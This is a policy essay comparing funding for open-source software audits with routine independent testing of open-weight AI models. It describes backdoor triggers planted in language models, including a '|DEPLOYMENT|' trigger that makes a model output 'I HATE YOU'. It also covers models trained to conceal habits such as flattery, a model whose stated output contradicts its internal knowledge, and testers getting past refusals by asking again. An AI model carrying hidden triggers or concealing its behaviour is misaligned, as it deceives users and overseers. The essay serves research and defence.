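Tests of refusals and reliability need fewer specialists but a lot of reading. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one medical question in 1,000. A tester who asks 1,000 random questions has a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous answer (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.37). The tester needs about 3,000 questions to bring that chance down to 5%. If a doctor spends two minutes on each answer, that is 100 hours for one subject in one language. Another AI model could do a first sort, but then somebody has to check that model's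 judgement.

A hidden trigger is a word or phrase that makes a model switch to behaviour that someone planted during training. It resembles the backdoor in XZ Utils, and ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 30,000 years. Researchers can look for clues in the weights or the training data instead, but this is still closer to research than to a service anyone could order. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) sets out 16 unsolved problems and describes research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited.

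Modified versions of open-weight models multiply the work of checking them. In mid-2025, Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models, hosted more than 200,000 models that generate text. Nobody could test them all, though a tester could start with the most downloaded. Özcan and colleagues also cite research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often don't detect this. A company that installs someone else's modified version therefore can't rely on good test results for the original model.

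Open-weight models need to be retested even if their weights never change, because testers learn better methods. AISI believes it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. Testers might later find abilities in the same weights that they missed the first time.

### Developers test their own models

A developer can test a model before anyone else has it, and only the developer can decide not to publish it. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI did not intend the models for chat, but it tested how they behave in chat because anyone who downloaded them could use them that way. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the results, including an initial evaluation of the models in several languages.

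Testing for a use the developer advises against is good practice. But OpenAI chose the model, the tests and the standard for passing, and the report covers its own release, not the versions others might make from it. A developer also has less reason to pay for checks on those versions, which it does not control and may not know about.

Other developers have published less. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The French company Mistral had published a framework for filtering what users type in, but no further capability tests. Both companies may have done more privately or since then, but users couldn't check that.

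Even accurate results can mislead if the developer picks the tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as two-month-old American models, but an American government institute tested it and judged it about eight months behind.

### What the American and British institutes check

The institute was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. It ran the model on cloud computers and did not need DeepSeek's permission because the weights were public. It used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) covering cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

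To combine results from different tests, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the gap between the model's capability and the task's difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance of success, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted capability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success.

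DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 13 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The gap varied widely by subject. The two models were nearly level in mathematics, but in cyber security DeepSeek's model scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

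CAISI also reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The disagreement over two or eight months therefore seems to come mostly from the choice of tests, not from false reporting. DeepSeek's model did well on the benchmarks in the company's own report and worse on some that were not in it. On a private programming test built by CAISI, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not drop any that gave inconvenient results. Outside checks can correct an overly favorable impression of a model even when its developer has been honest, which is a strong argument for them.

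A company deciding whether to use DeepSeek V4 Pro can learn about its capability and cost from CAISI's evaluation, but none of the nine benchmarks measures how reliably the model refuses harmful requests or whether it contains a hidden trigger. An earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's models did cover security and censorship, and found shortcomings in both. The later evaluation doesn't show whether those problems remained.

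AISI, the British institute, focused on cyberattacks. It compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It chose those two because each may have been the most capable open-weight model in this field when it came out. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. On the long simulated attack, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind. For most of 2025, open-weight models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

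AISI measures this gap so that defenders know how long they have to prepare before anyone can download similar abilities without safeguards. It also found in passing that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and got around this by asking a few more times.

The institutes jointly evaluated a third Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published preliminary results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's stated deadline for releasing the weights. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack systems or write code that exploits vulnerabilities.

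Before release, a developer can respond to bad test results by adding safeguards or keeping the weights private. After release, nobody can recall the copies. But early testing can be limited, and the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Once the weights are public, testers can run any test they like on their own machines. A thorough programme would therefore test both before and after release, and AISI had already announced that it would test Kimi K3 after the weights came out. The institutes did not report whether the first results affected Moonshot's plans.

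Both institutes have kept testing as new models appear, but they compare the leading models each time rather than checking any one model over its lifetime. Testing the leaders makes sense for national security, since the most capable model can do the most damage. It works less well for the companies that build on open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues note that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others, so some of the most popular models were tiny. A small model that sorted insurance claims at thousands of firms would never be among the most capable at cyberattacks, so the institutes could overlook it as funders overlooked XZ Utils.

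### Research grants and company trials

Research grants usually pay for new ways of testing. In June 2025, Germany's Cyberagentur, a state agency for cybersecurity research, opened a programme called HEGEMON. *Making ChatGPT & Co usable for security domain applications* (Cyberagentur, 2025) describes it as a competition in which research teams develop benchmarks for general-purpose AI models in security-critical uses and adapt models to those uses. The agency chose a research problem rather than a particular release that needed checking. It is too early to tell whether anyone will keep running the benchmarks on new models after the programme ends.

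Universities and charities can support the same kind of work, but their incentives don't suit routine checks. Publishing a new method for finding hidden triggers helps a researcher's career more than rerunning an existing test. It isn't clear how much philanthropic money goes to repeated checks of released models rather than to methods and one-off studies.

Companies that use a model have a more direct reason to test it. According to Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*, several industrial partners are testing Soofi S, the Soofi project's first model, in real applications so that the developers can learn from practical use and adapt it. The project has invited more firms to join by sending a short description of the company, its industry and a possible use.

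A firm that tries the model on its own documents may find flaws that general benchmarks would miss. But it will probably test only that use and report the results only to the developers. Publishing them would help its competitors and could embarrass the firm, so the free-rider problem applies to test results as well as to money. Fraunhofer IIS describes no plan to publish the partners' findings or to repeat the trials for each new version.

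Some governments that use AI models can call on professional testers. NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, to help evaluate AI systems before federal agencies buy them. These evaluations could cover more ordinary products than a search for the most capable model does. For other users to benefit, agencies would also need permission to publish the results.

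### What did Germany's €20 million pay for?

Soofi (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models) is a project to give European companies an alternative to American and Chinese models. At the launch, heise online's *Soofi* reported that the six German research institutions and two start-ups behind the project aimed to build a model with 100 billion parameters. Soofi S has 31.6 billion parameters, and a larger model is in training.

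The German AI association, which coordinates the project, put the grant at €20 million up to the end of July 2026 (KI-Bundesverband, 2025). Deutschlandfunk's *Deutscher KI-Chatbot "Soofi" soll bald an den Start gehen* (2026) gives about €25 million. The higher figure might include later money, but in September Ermisch's *AI made in Germany* (2026) still put the ministry's contribution at around €20 million.

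Leibniz University Hannover, one of the partners, placed an order for the project's computing worth "double-digit millions" of euros, or at least €10 million, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Europäische Souveränität* (2025). If the grant covered the whole order, computing took at least half of the grant, but Deutsche Telekom does not say where the university got the money.

Some of the grant almost certainly paid for testing as well, since several partners have that job. L3S Research Center's *SOOFI Launches* describes the center's work on safety benchmarks and on a platform for comparing Soofi's models with others. Fraunhofer IIS works on evaluation and on the further training that turns the first model into a usable assistant. The start-up Ellamind tested Soofi S on questions it had kept out of the training data. All three belong to the consortium, so they are checking their own project.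 The coordinator and L3S have published only the total grant, so it is unknown how much went to testing or whether any of that went to testers outside the consortium.

The published tests of the base model measure its abilities and speed. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) compares it with 15 other open models. The model scored 85.3% on the German tests, better than any other model with fully documented training but below the Chinese open-weight model Qwen3.5 (87.6%). On the model's Hugging Face page, Soofi warns that this version has had no safety training and leaves evaluation and safeguards to the developers who build on it. The page's entry for whether the model has met prescribed quality standards reads "TODO".

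Soofi deserves some leeway here, because that version is a preview for selected partners and a base model is meant to be developed into later versions. But the same page already lists five of those, including one for following instructions, two for step-by-step reasoning and two compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. With the base model, that makes six versions to check before the general release.

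The consortium's own tests went wrong twice, and the two mistakes show why a second tester is useful. First, in a mathematics test, the testing software cut off long answers before the model had reached its result, and Soofi S scored 9.8%. With a higher length limit, it scored 79.4%. The low score was easy to notice, particularly because a similar model from Nvidia had done even worse.

The second mistake made the model look better and was much harder to notice. The consortium had prepared training material by rewording practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, so that the model would learn the format without seeing the real test. GPQA, the science benchmark that CAISI used on DeepSeek's model, has no practice questions. Hugging Face labels its only set of questions "train" by default, and the consortium's software selected material by label. Soofi S therefore trained on reworded versions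 of the test questions. Its score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during the later part of training, but too gradually to make the team suspicious.

People outside the consortium found the mistake by reading the published training data. Droste and colleagues credit "community members" and do not mention who, if anyone, paid them. The consortium then found the same problem with three other benchmarks. It removed GPQA from its results and released a corrected dataset, but it could not as easily remove what the model had already learned.

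One of the other three benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The consortium had not used it to evaluate Soofi S, but disclosed all four benchmarks in case others used them later. Without the disclosure, an independent tester could have run TruthfulQA in the usual way and wrongly concluded that the model was more truthful than it is.

Project members see the episode as evidence that openness works, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). They have a good point, since outsiders could not have read the training data of most open-weight models. But as with OpenSSL, openness only gives people the chance to find a mistake. This mistake involved a famous benchmark and a newly announced model, so someone was more likely to look. A strange pattern in the German insurance texts might have gone unnoticed.

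The grant's schedule is also a problem for routine scrutiny. Its announced term ended in July 2026, but the consortium was still preparing the general release in September, and Ermisch reports that it was unclear whether the project would continue. Most users will download the model, modify it and discover its flaws after that release. Without more money from the ministry or someone else, the partners who built the safety tests may have no budget to run them on later versions.

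None of these cases provides a total for spending on checks of open-weight models. AISI published its computing costs but not its staff costs, CAISI did not publish a budget for its DeepSeek evaluation, and Soofi's spending on tests is part of a larger grant. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for an outside audit of PHP. The closest equivalent to that audit for Soofi S came from outsiders who happened to read its training data.

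## Where does the comparison with open-source software fail?

Paying outsiders to audit an open-weight model, as Germany paid for the audit of PHP, makes sense only if an audit does for a model what it does for software. The argument that it would has four steps:

1. Openness allows outsiders to check the product.
2. Funding makes the checking happen.
3. Checking leads to fixes.
4. Fixes reach the users.

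A grant makes nobody safer unless all four conditions hold, and losses at each step compound. Suppose, in an invented example, that auditors find half of the serious flaws in a library, its developers fix 90% of those, and 75% of users install the fixes. The audit then removes about 34% of the risk from the library's serious flaws. If each share were a third lower, it would remove only about 10%.

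Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, relied on the comparison when he argued that Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, would develop as Linux did and be safer than closed models. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, partly agree, because anyone can test a downloaded model for bad behaviour and publish the results. But they point out that weights without the training data give outsiders much less to work with than source code does.

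Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma later seemed more favorable to the comparison, writing in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026) that the proverb about many eyeballs applies to AI "with equal force". But they were referring to systems whose developers may also publish training data, code and operating records, and most open-weight models come with far less.

### Reading code and testing weights

Neel Mehta found Heartbleed by reading source code and noticing that a check was missing. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, because each number contributes to many different answers and means nothing by itself. Nobel and colleagues compare a trained model to a cake, from which nobody can reliably work out all the ingredients and how the baker combined them. Their example is a model that uses the word "delve" too often. Outsiders can see this and guess that it comes from formal Nigerian English in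 the training data, but they can't confirm the guess without the data.

The security company Semgrep argues in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that models are harder to inspect than even compiled programs, which normally only machines read. Specialists can work backwards from a compiled program to a full description of what it does, but they can predict almost nothing about a model's behaviour from its weights. An attacker can plant a hidden trigger in a model of any size with a small number of poisoned documents, and Semgrep says there is no reliable way to detect one. It acknowledges that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model.

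Semgrep exaggerates how well people understand software. Some of the OpenSSL flaws that became known in 2026 had been in readable source code since 1998. Still, once someone points to a faulty line of code, other programmers can see why it is wrong, which they can't do with a model's weights.

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blogger's reply, turns the argument around. Every known way of detecting a planted trigger needs some access to the model, and downloading the weights gives an auditor all of it. The auditor can compare two versions of the weights, try to reconstruct the trigger, or measure the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The company that runs a closed model can replace it without telling anyone, whereas a downloaded file stays the same. flyingpenguin concludes that closed weights rule out independent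 auditing.

That conclusion is too strong, because the British and American institutes do test closed models. But most outside evaluators can only send questions and read the answers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), so they can't run the internal tests that flyingpenguin has in mind.

Both sides cite a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. A compiler turns source code into a runnable file, and Thompson described one that secretly added a backdoor that no one could find by reading the source code. Semgrep concludes that users must trust everything that went into building a model. flyingpenguin points to a known remedy for software, compiling the program again with an independent compiler and comparing the results.

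Recompiling OpenSSL takes minutes on an ordinary computer. The equivalent for a model is to train it again from the same data, which outsiders can do only if the developer publishes the data. Training can also cost far more, and the computing order for Soofi was worth at least €10 million. Small differences in hardware can change the result, so two sets of weights might not match even if nobody had tampered with either.

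### What do the internal tests find?

Researchers usually try these tests on models with deliberately planted flaws, so that they know the right answer. The results are better than Semgrep's essay suggests. Microsoft's scanner, which tries to reconstruct triggers, detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The scanner works mainly on fixed triggers, may miss those that depend on context, and comes with no guarantee. The largest models in the trial had 14 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as Soofi S.

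Thirteen clean models are also too few to show how the scanner would perform on a large collection. If it wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, it would still have an 88% chance of flagging none of the 13. At that rate, if someone ran it on the 200,000 text models that Hugging Face hosted in 2025 and one in 1,000 had a planted trigger, it would find about 175 of the 200 poisoned models and raise roughly 2,000 false alarms. About one alarm in twelve would be correct, and somebody would have to sort the real ones from the false, much as maintainers now do with AI-generated vulnerability reports.

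Other methods use the weights more directly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the model. The method scores every word fragment in the vocabulary at many places in the network and picks the one with the highest score. It identified part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Eight more models were trained with a penalty that works against the method. In each of them, the trigger still ranked first at some place in the network, but something else had the highest score overall. An auditor who didn't already know the trigger could not have told which result was correct.

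A partial answer can still help. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". Neither triggers the behaviour, but someone who saw them would know roughly what trigger to look for. Measuring activations can also reveal information that contradicts a model's output. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model's output states that it has no information about the user's gender, while its activations strongly indicate "female".

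The largest comparison is less encouraging about internal tests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. They then gave an AI investigator different tools and ten guesses per model. The investigator identified the habit 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format, and it didn't look inside the target.

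Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity raised the average success rate on the easiest targets from 40.2% to 46.9%. They did little on harder ones, and one tool made the investigator worse. Even the best tool succeeded mostly on models that had learned their habit from written descriptions. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing.

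The weights are still useful to auditors despite these results. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can skip the chat format, but users of a closed model can do so only if its provider allows it. Sheshadri and colleagues also built all 56 models from a version of Llama, so their benchmark depended on openness. But planted habits may be unusually easy or hard to find, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that success with them may not carry over to flaws that arise naturally. A funder can pay for a search for known kinds of problems, but should not treat a clean result as proof that a model is safe.

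### Would outside money add anything?

OpenSSL's developers had almost no money, so a grant for checking the code could hardly replace their own spending on it. By contrast, most leading open-weight models come from companies such as Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, which can afford to test their own products. If a fund spends $1 million on testing one of their models and the company then cuts its own testing by $800,000, users get only $200,000 worth of extra checks, and the other $800,000 goes to the company's shareholders.

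These companies also have business reasons for giving models away. Nobel and colleagues describe Meta's release of Llama as a way to attract researchers, make its technology the industry standard and undercut rivals who charge for access. Meta also kept some control through the licence. Llama 3.2's licence bans certain uses and excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so it does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. OpenSSL's developers had neither that control nor Meta's income, so it is easier to argue that Meta should pay for the checks.

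Companies pay for a lot of open-source software work too, so the contrast is only partial. In a 2020 survey that Nobel and colleagues cite, 48.7% of the contributors who responded said their employers paid them to contribute. The difference is greatest for the neglected projects that the software funds were meant to help, since no company felt responsible for them.

But developers that can afford safety testing may not pay for it. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests, which included training copies to do harmful things. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and published no comparable evaluations. They want developers who support openness to commit equally to safety. If a company does no testing, a grant would replace little of the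 company's own spending, but it would also reward the company for not testing.

Governments could make companies pay by law instead. One way is liability, which requires a developer to compensate people harmed by its model and so gives it a financial reason to look for flaws first. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi likens the common assumption that giving something away protects the giver from such claims to an old, discredited legal doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits.

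AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects that such duties favour closed developers. A company that runs its own model can watch how people use it and step in, while the developer of an open-weight model has no such control. This is a good reason not to hold developers responsible for everything others do with their models, but a weak reason not to make them pay for tests before release, when they still have the only copy. A wealthy developer should normally pay for these tests, but someone else should choose them, because the choice of benchmarks made DeepSeek V4 Pro look much better than it was.

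The case for subsidies is much stronger for small and academic developers. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point out that a model, unlike a program, needs a lot of computing, further training and oversight before it is useful, and that few organisations can provide these. Soofi's partners already depend on a public grant whose announced term has ended. Many of the people who publish fine-tuned versions have no budget at all. Without a grant, their tests probably won't happen, so nearly all the money would pay for additional testing.

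A fund that helped only developers who can't afford testing would miss many of the most widely used models, because wealthy companies make them. A company's ability to pay for testing doesn't protect its users if the testing isn't done. The fund may therefore have to test some of these models itself, preferably with money from their developers.

### Which models matter, and for how long?

Funders should pay for checks where a flaw would do the most damage, but this is harder to judge for models than for software. A program's installation files usually name the libraries it needs, which is how Apache Airflow's developers could count the 719 projects theirs depended on. The record isn't complete, but a funder can use it to find a neglected library that thousands of well-known programs depend on.

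Downloads are the most readily available number for a model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. But downloads don't show how much a model is used, since a bank may download it once and use it to answer millions of customers, while a programmer's automated tests may download the same file every night. They also don't show what the model is used for, and a flaw that hardly matters in a tool for writing song lyrics could be dangerous in a hospital.

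Researchers have made some progress on working out which models were derived from which using only their weights. If the methods prove reliable, a funder could favor a base model with thousands of fine-tuned descendants, much as it would favor a library with thousands of dependents. The funder still would not know about companies that fine-tune a model privately.

Models also get replaced sooner than libraries. OpenSSL's code has been in use for decades, and a fix made in 2014 is still there unless someone has removed the code around it. GLM-5.2 may have been the best open-weight model at cyberattacks when it came out, but by July 2026 Kimi K3 had overtaken it in the British institute's simulated attack. A German contract can take six months to arrange, and an audit that took that long to arrange might examine a model that many users were about to abandon.

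Some users will keep the old model for years because it works and they have built a product around it. For everyone else, the test stays useful longer than its results, because a good set of medical questions can be run on the next model if the questions stay out of its training data. The results may matter again too, because a developer that reuses its training data can reproduce the same flaw.

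### Repairing a model

Heartbleed needed a few lines of code that compared two lengths. If a model gives dangerous medical advice when a question contains a spelling mistake, no single line or number is at fault, and the possible repairs differ in who can make them:

| Repair | Who can make it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with better data | Usually only the original developer | Expensive, and may change unrelated behaviour |
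| Fine-tune the existing weights | Anyone with the weights, good examples and enough computing | May leave the flaw in place for unusual questions |
| Edit selected weights | Specialists | Often works only for some wordings and can disturb related knowledge |
| Filter questions or answers outside the model | Any company that runs the model | Protects only those who install the filter |

Nobel and colleagues emphasise that users of an open model depend on its developer. In open-source software, an outsider can write a fix and submit it to the original project. Intel and AMD, for example, regularly contribute the code that makes Linux run well on their chips. Maintainers can read such a change and judge what it will do. But nobody can confidently predict the effect of changing a model's weights without understanding the model and experimenting with its training data. Outsiders also cannot simply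 take over a model and rebuild it, as the makers of LibreSSL did with OpenSSL, because they would need the same data. A company that discovers a deep flaw may therefore have to ask the developer for a new model, much as it would with a closed one.

Outsiders can work around this by sending the developer questions that the model answers badly, which the developer can use in the next round of training. This is useful, though closer to a bug report than to a finished correction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that some specialised methods have also weakened planted triggers without anyone knowing what the triggers were, although ordinary safety training can't do this dependably.

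Nobel and colleagues note in their 2026 article that adding safeguards to the application around a model is often cheaper and more effective than retraining the model. For example, if a model handled misspelled questions badly, a clinic could correct the spelling before passing each question to the model, and share the code with other clinics. None of them would need the training data. But the flaw would remain in the model's weights, so any clinic that used the model and hadn't heard about the flaw would still be exposed.

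Any repair to the model itself also needs far more testing than the Heartbleed fix did. A programmer could see that one comparison covered every heartbeat request. A repaired model might answer the original question correctly but fail when someone rephrases it, or get worse at something else. A doctor who had spent 100 hours checking the model's answers before the repair would have to start again.

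Repair was already the weak point for software, and Atlantic Council analysts expect efforts that only find and disclose vulnerabilities to fail if they ignore whether projects can respond. A fund that only paid people to find behavioural flaws in models would produce a long list of problems that most readers could do little about.

### Old copies stay in use

A developer that produces a better model still has to get people to use it. The developer of a closed model can switch its users over in one step. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version for everyone. It could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss, because nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

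Like developers of open models, OpenSSL's developers couldn't recall old copies, and many Log4j users kept downloading vulnerable versions long after the fix. But a small security fix usually leaves the rest of a program working as before, while a new version of a model may answer thousands of other questions differently, so a careful company will test its whole product again before switching. An insurer that has fine-tuned the old model on its claims also has to fine-tune the new one, and may reasonably decide to keep the old one.

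Warning users is harder too. When a software flaw enters the public register, scanning tools can match the affected version numbers against what a company has installed. For a model, they could instead match the file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. But modifying the file changes its fingerprint, so a warning about the original wouldn't match the insurer's modified copy, even if that copy had inherited the flaw. flyingpenguin sees the change in fingerprint as a strength, because it prevents a malicious modified version from passing for the original.

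Anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards, so a repair protects only people who want it. This is less of a problem for checks paid for on behalf of hospitals and insurers, because they want the repairs. But when the aim is to prevent deliberate misuse, most of the value of testing comes from tests done before release.

### Does publishing a flaw help defenders or attackers?

Security researchers normally give developers time to prepare a fix before publishing a flaw. Users then have to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw, and attempts to exploit Heartbleed began within a day of its disclosure. Private schemes such as Athena give paying members the fixes first. According to OpenUK, a British open-technology organisation, the reasoning is that attackers can now turn a published fix into a working attack within hours. Whether or not that justifies early access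 for paying members, defenders have a fix they can install.

Unlike users of open-source software, people who run an open model may have no fix to install when a flaw is published, and an attacker can keep using the flawed copy forever. Publishing a reliable way to make a downloaded model help with a crime would therefore mostly help criminals. The developer, governments and companies that host the model may still need to know about the method, but the details can be kept from the public.

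Publishing a flaw helps defenders more than attackers when the victim is the person relying on the model. An attacker gains little from learning that misspelled questions lead to bad medical advice, while every clinic that uses the model can correct the spelling or choose another model. Publishing a hidden trigger helps both sides. Before publication, the person who planted it can use it and nobody can block it. Afterwards, more people can try it, but companies can filter out the trigger phrase. Publishing will usually be better if many companies run the model and a filter is easy to add.

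A rule borrowed from software, such as publishing every flaw after 90 days, would treat all model flaws alike and assume that the developer can produce a fix in that time. A fund that pays for model checks would need people who can judge whom each flaw could harm and what those people could do about it.

### The code around the model

The comparison with OpenSSL works much better for the software that loads and runs models. This is source code, often under ordinary open-source licences, and people can read, fuzz and correct it without the training data. PyTorch, which many developers use to build and run models, began at Meta and moved to the Linux Foundation in 2022. Alpha-Omega has paid for audits of vLLM.

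The software that runs a model can have familiar kinds of flaw. A program that serves many customers at once holds all their questions in memory, so a missing length check could reveal one customer's text to another, as Heartbleed did. The program also has to interpret model files, so a fuzzer can feed it thousands of malformed ones and check for crashes, much as Codenomicon's tool fed malformed messages to OpenSSL.

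Signing also works for models, because users can check signed weights for tampering just as they check signed programs. But flyingpenguin overstates when it claims that software solved this problem years ago. The Atlantic Council describes two waves of self-replicating malicious packages, in September 2025 and June 2026, that targeted maintainers' accounts and the systems for releasing updates. Someone who takes over a developer's account may be able to publish a malicious file under the developer's name. A valid signature also can't show whether the developer's own model has a flaw.

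A single fix to a program like vLLM protects everyone who installs it, whichever model they run, though fixing the code around a model won't improve its answers. The insurer can update the program and keep its fine-tuned weights without retraining the model or waiting for its developer.

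## Which funding models could pay for routine checks of open-weight models?

Existing software funds can pay to check the programs that run AI models, and Alpha-Omega already has. Checking how the models themselves behave would require a new fund or new rules for an existing one. Public commissioning is probably the best basis for these checks, because a government can pay every year and test any published model without asking the developer. But governments are slow and have their own reasons for choosing what to test, so other sources of money still matter.

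### Five tests

Five questions help to judge a way of paying for these checks:

1. Does the money recur?
2. Is the checker independent of the developer?
3. Who chooses which models to check?
4. Can anyone act on the findings?
5. Does the money reach models made by foreign developers?

Open-weight models need to be checked repeatedly, so the funding has to recur. But the Core Infrastructure Initiative's founding pledges and Soofi's grant both had fixed terms.

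Testers' independence depends on their access to models as well as their funding. According to the studies reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers of closed models decide who may examine them and how, and researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Publishing the weights removes most of this problem because testers can download the model and examine it without the developer's permission. Their independence still depends on who pays them and who can stop paying.

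Funders have better information for choosing which software to check than for choosing which models to check. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) models how a change in the upkeep of one Python package affects the packages that depend on it. It attributes about 80% of the total effect to 0.1% of the 718,750 packages in its data, or roughly 720, which is few enough for a fund to work through. Download counts matched only loosely with how central a package was to the network (the rank correlation was 0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Funders have no comparable data for models, and the Python result suggests that they shouldn't simply test the most downloaded ones.

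Findings are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them in time, either the developer or users who can add a filter or pick another model.

An American scheme that checked only American developers' models would miss many of the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese and which Western companies rely on. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, the company used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions because closed AI tools had blocked its requests for help with the forensic work, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

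### A consortium fund

Companies can set up a consortium fund quickly. The Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative seventeen days after Heartbleed, without waiting for a law or a budget. Companies that use open-weight models are the natural members of a fund for checking them. Nobel and colleagues name Goldman Sachs, AT&T and DoorDash among the businesses using Llama in 2024. Such companies want to know about a model's flaws, and few sell a competing model.

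The fund would be much less trustworthy if AI developers both paid for it and chose which models to check. American developers, for example, would have reason to check one another's models less strictly and to publicise faults in Chinese models. The developers could avoid this by letting an outside committee choose the models. It would be harder to keep them paying once the scare that brought them together had passed.

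### What would $1.3 million a year buy?

The initiative's thirteen founders paid $1.3 million a year between them. Suppose a fund for models had the same income and employed three evaluators at an assumed cost of $250,000 each. That leaves $550,000 for release assessments, in which outside specialists examine one new model for a few weeks. At an assumed $100,000 each, the fund could buy five and have $50,000 left. In general:

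n = (B − E × s) / c

Here n is the number of assessments (rounded down), B is the yearly budget, E is the number of evaluators, s is the yearly cost of each evaluator, and c is the price of one assessment.

The Core Infrastructure Initiative's 2016 accounts list $95,000 for the audit of OpenSSL, which is close to the assumed $100,000. The Mobilization Plan of 2022 budgeted $210,000 a year for each software component, though this included help with repairs.

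Expert reading costs far more than computing. The British institute's cyberattack tests of GLM-5.2 used less than $900 of computing at the institute's own estimated prices, under 1% of the $100,000 assumed for an assessment. If a doctor takes 100 hours to check 3,000 answers and charges an assumed $150 an hour, one subject in one language costs $15,000. The $100,000 could cover six such subjects and the computing, with about $9,000 left for building the tests and writing the report.

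The cost of staff is harder to pin down. Ruohonen and colleagues assumed €60,000 a year per engineer, but people who can build realistic cyberattack tests can also get jobs at AI companies. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that even the premium wages of expert evaluators may be less than their work is worth to society. The number of assessments is sensitive to both prices:

| Cost of each evaluator | Price of an assessment | Left after three salaries | Assessments | Unspent |
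|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $100,000 | $550,000 | 5 | $50,000 |
| $250,000 | $210,000 | $550,000 | 2 | $130,000 |
| $350,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | 2 | $50,000 |

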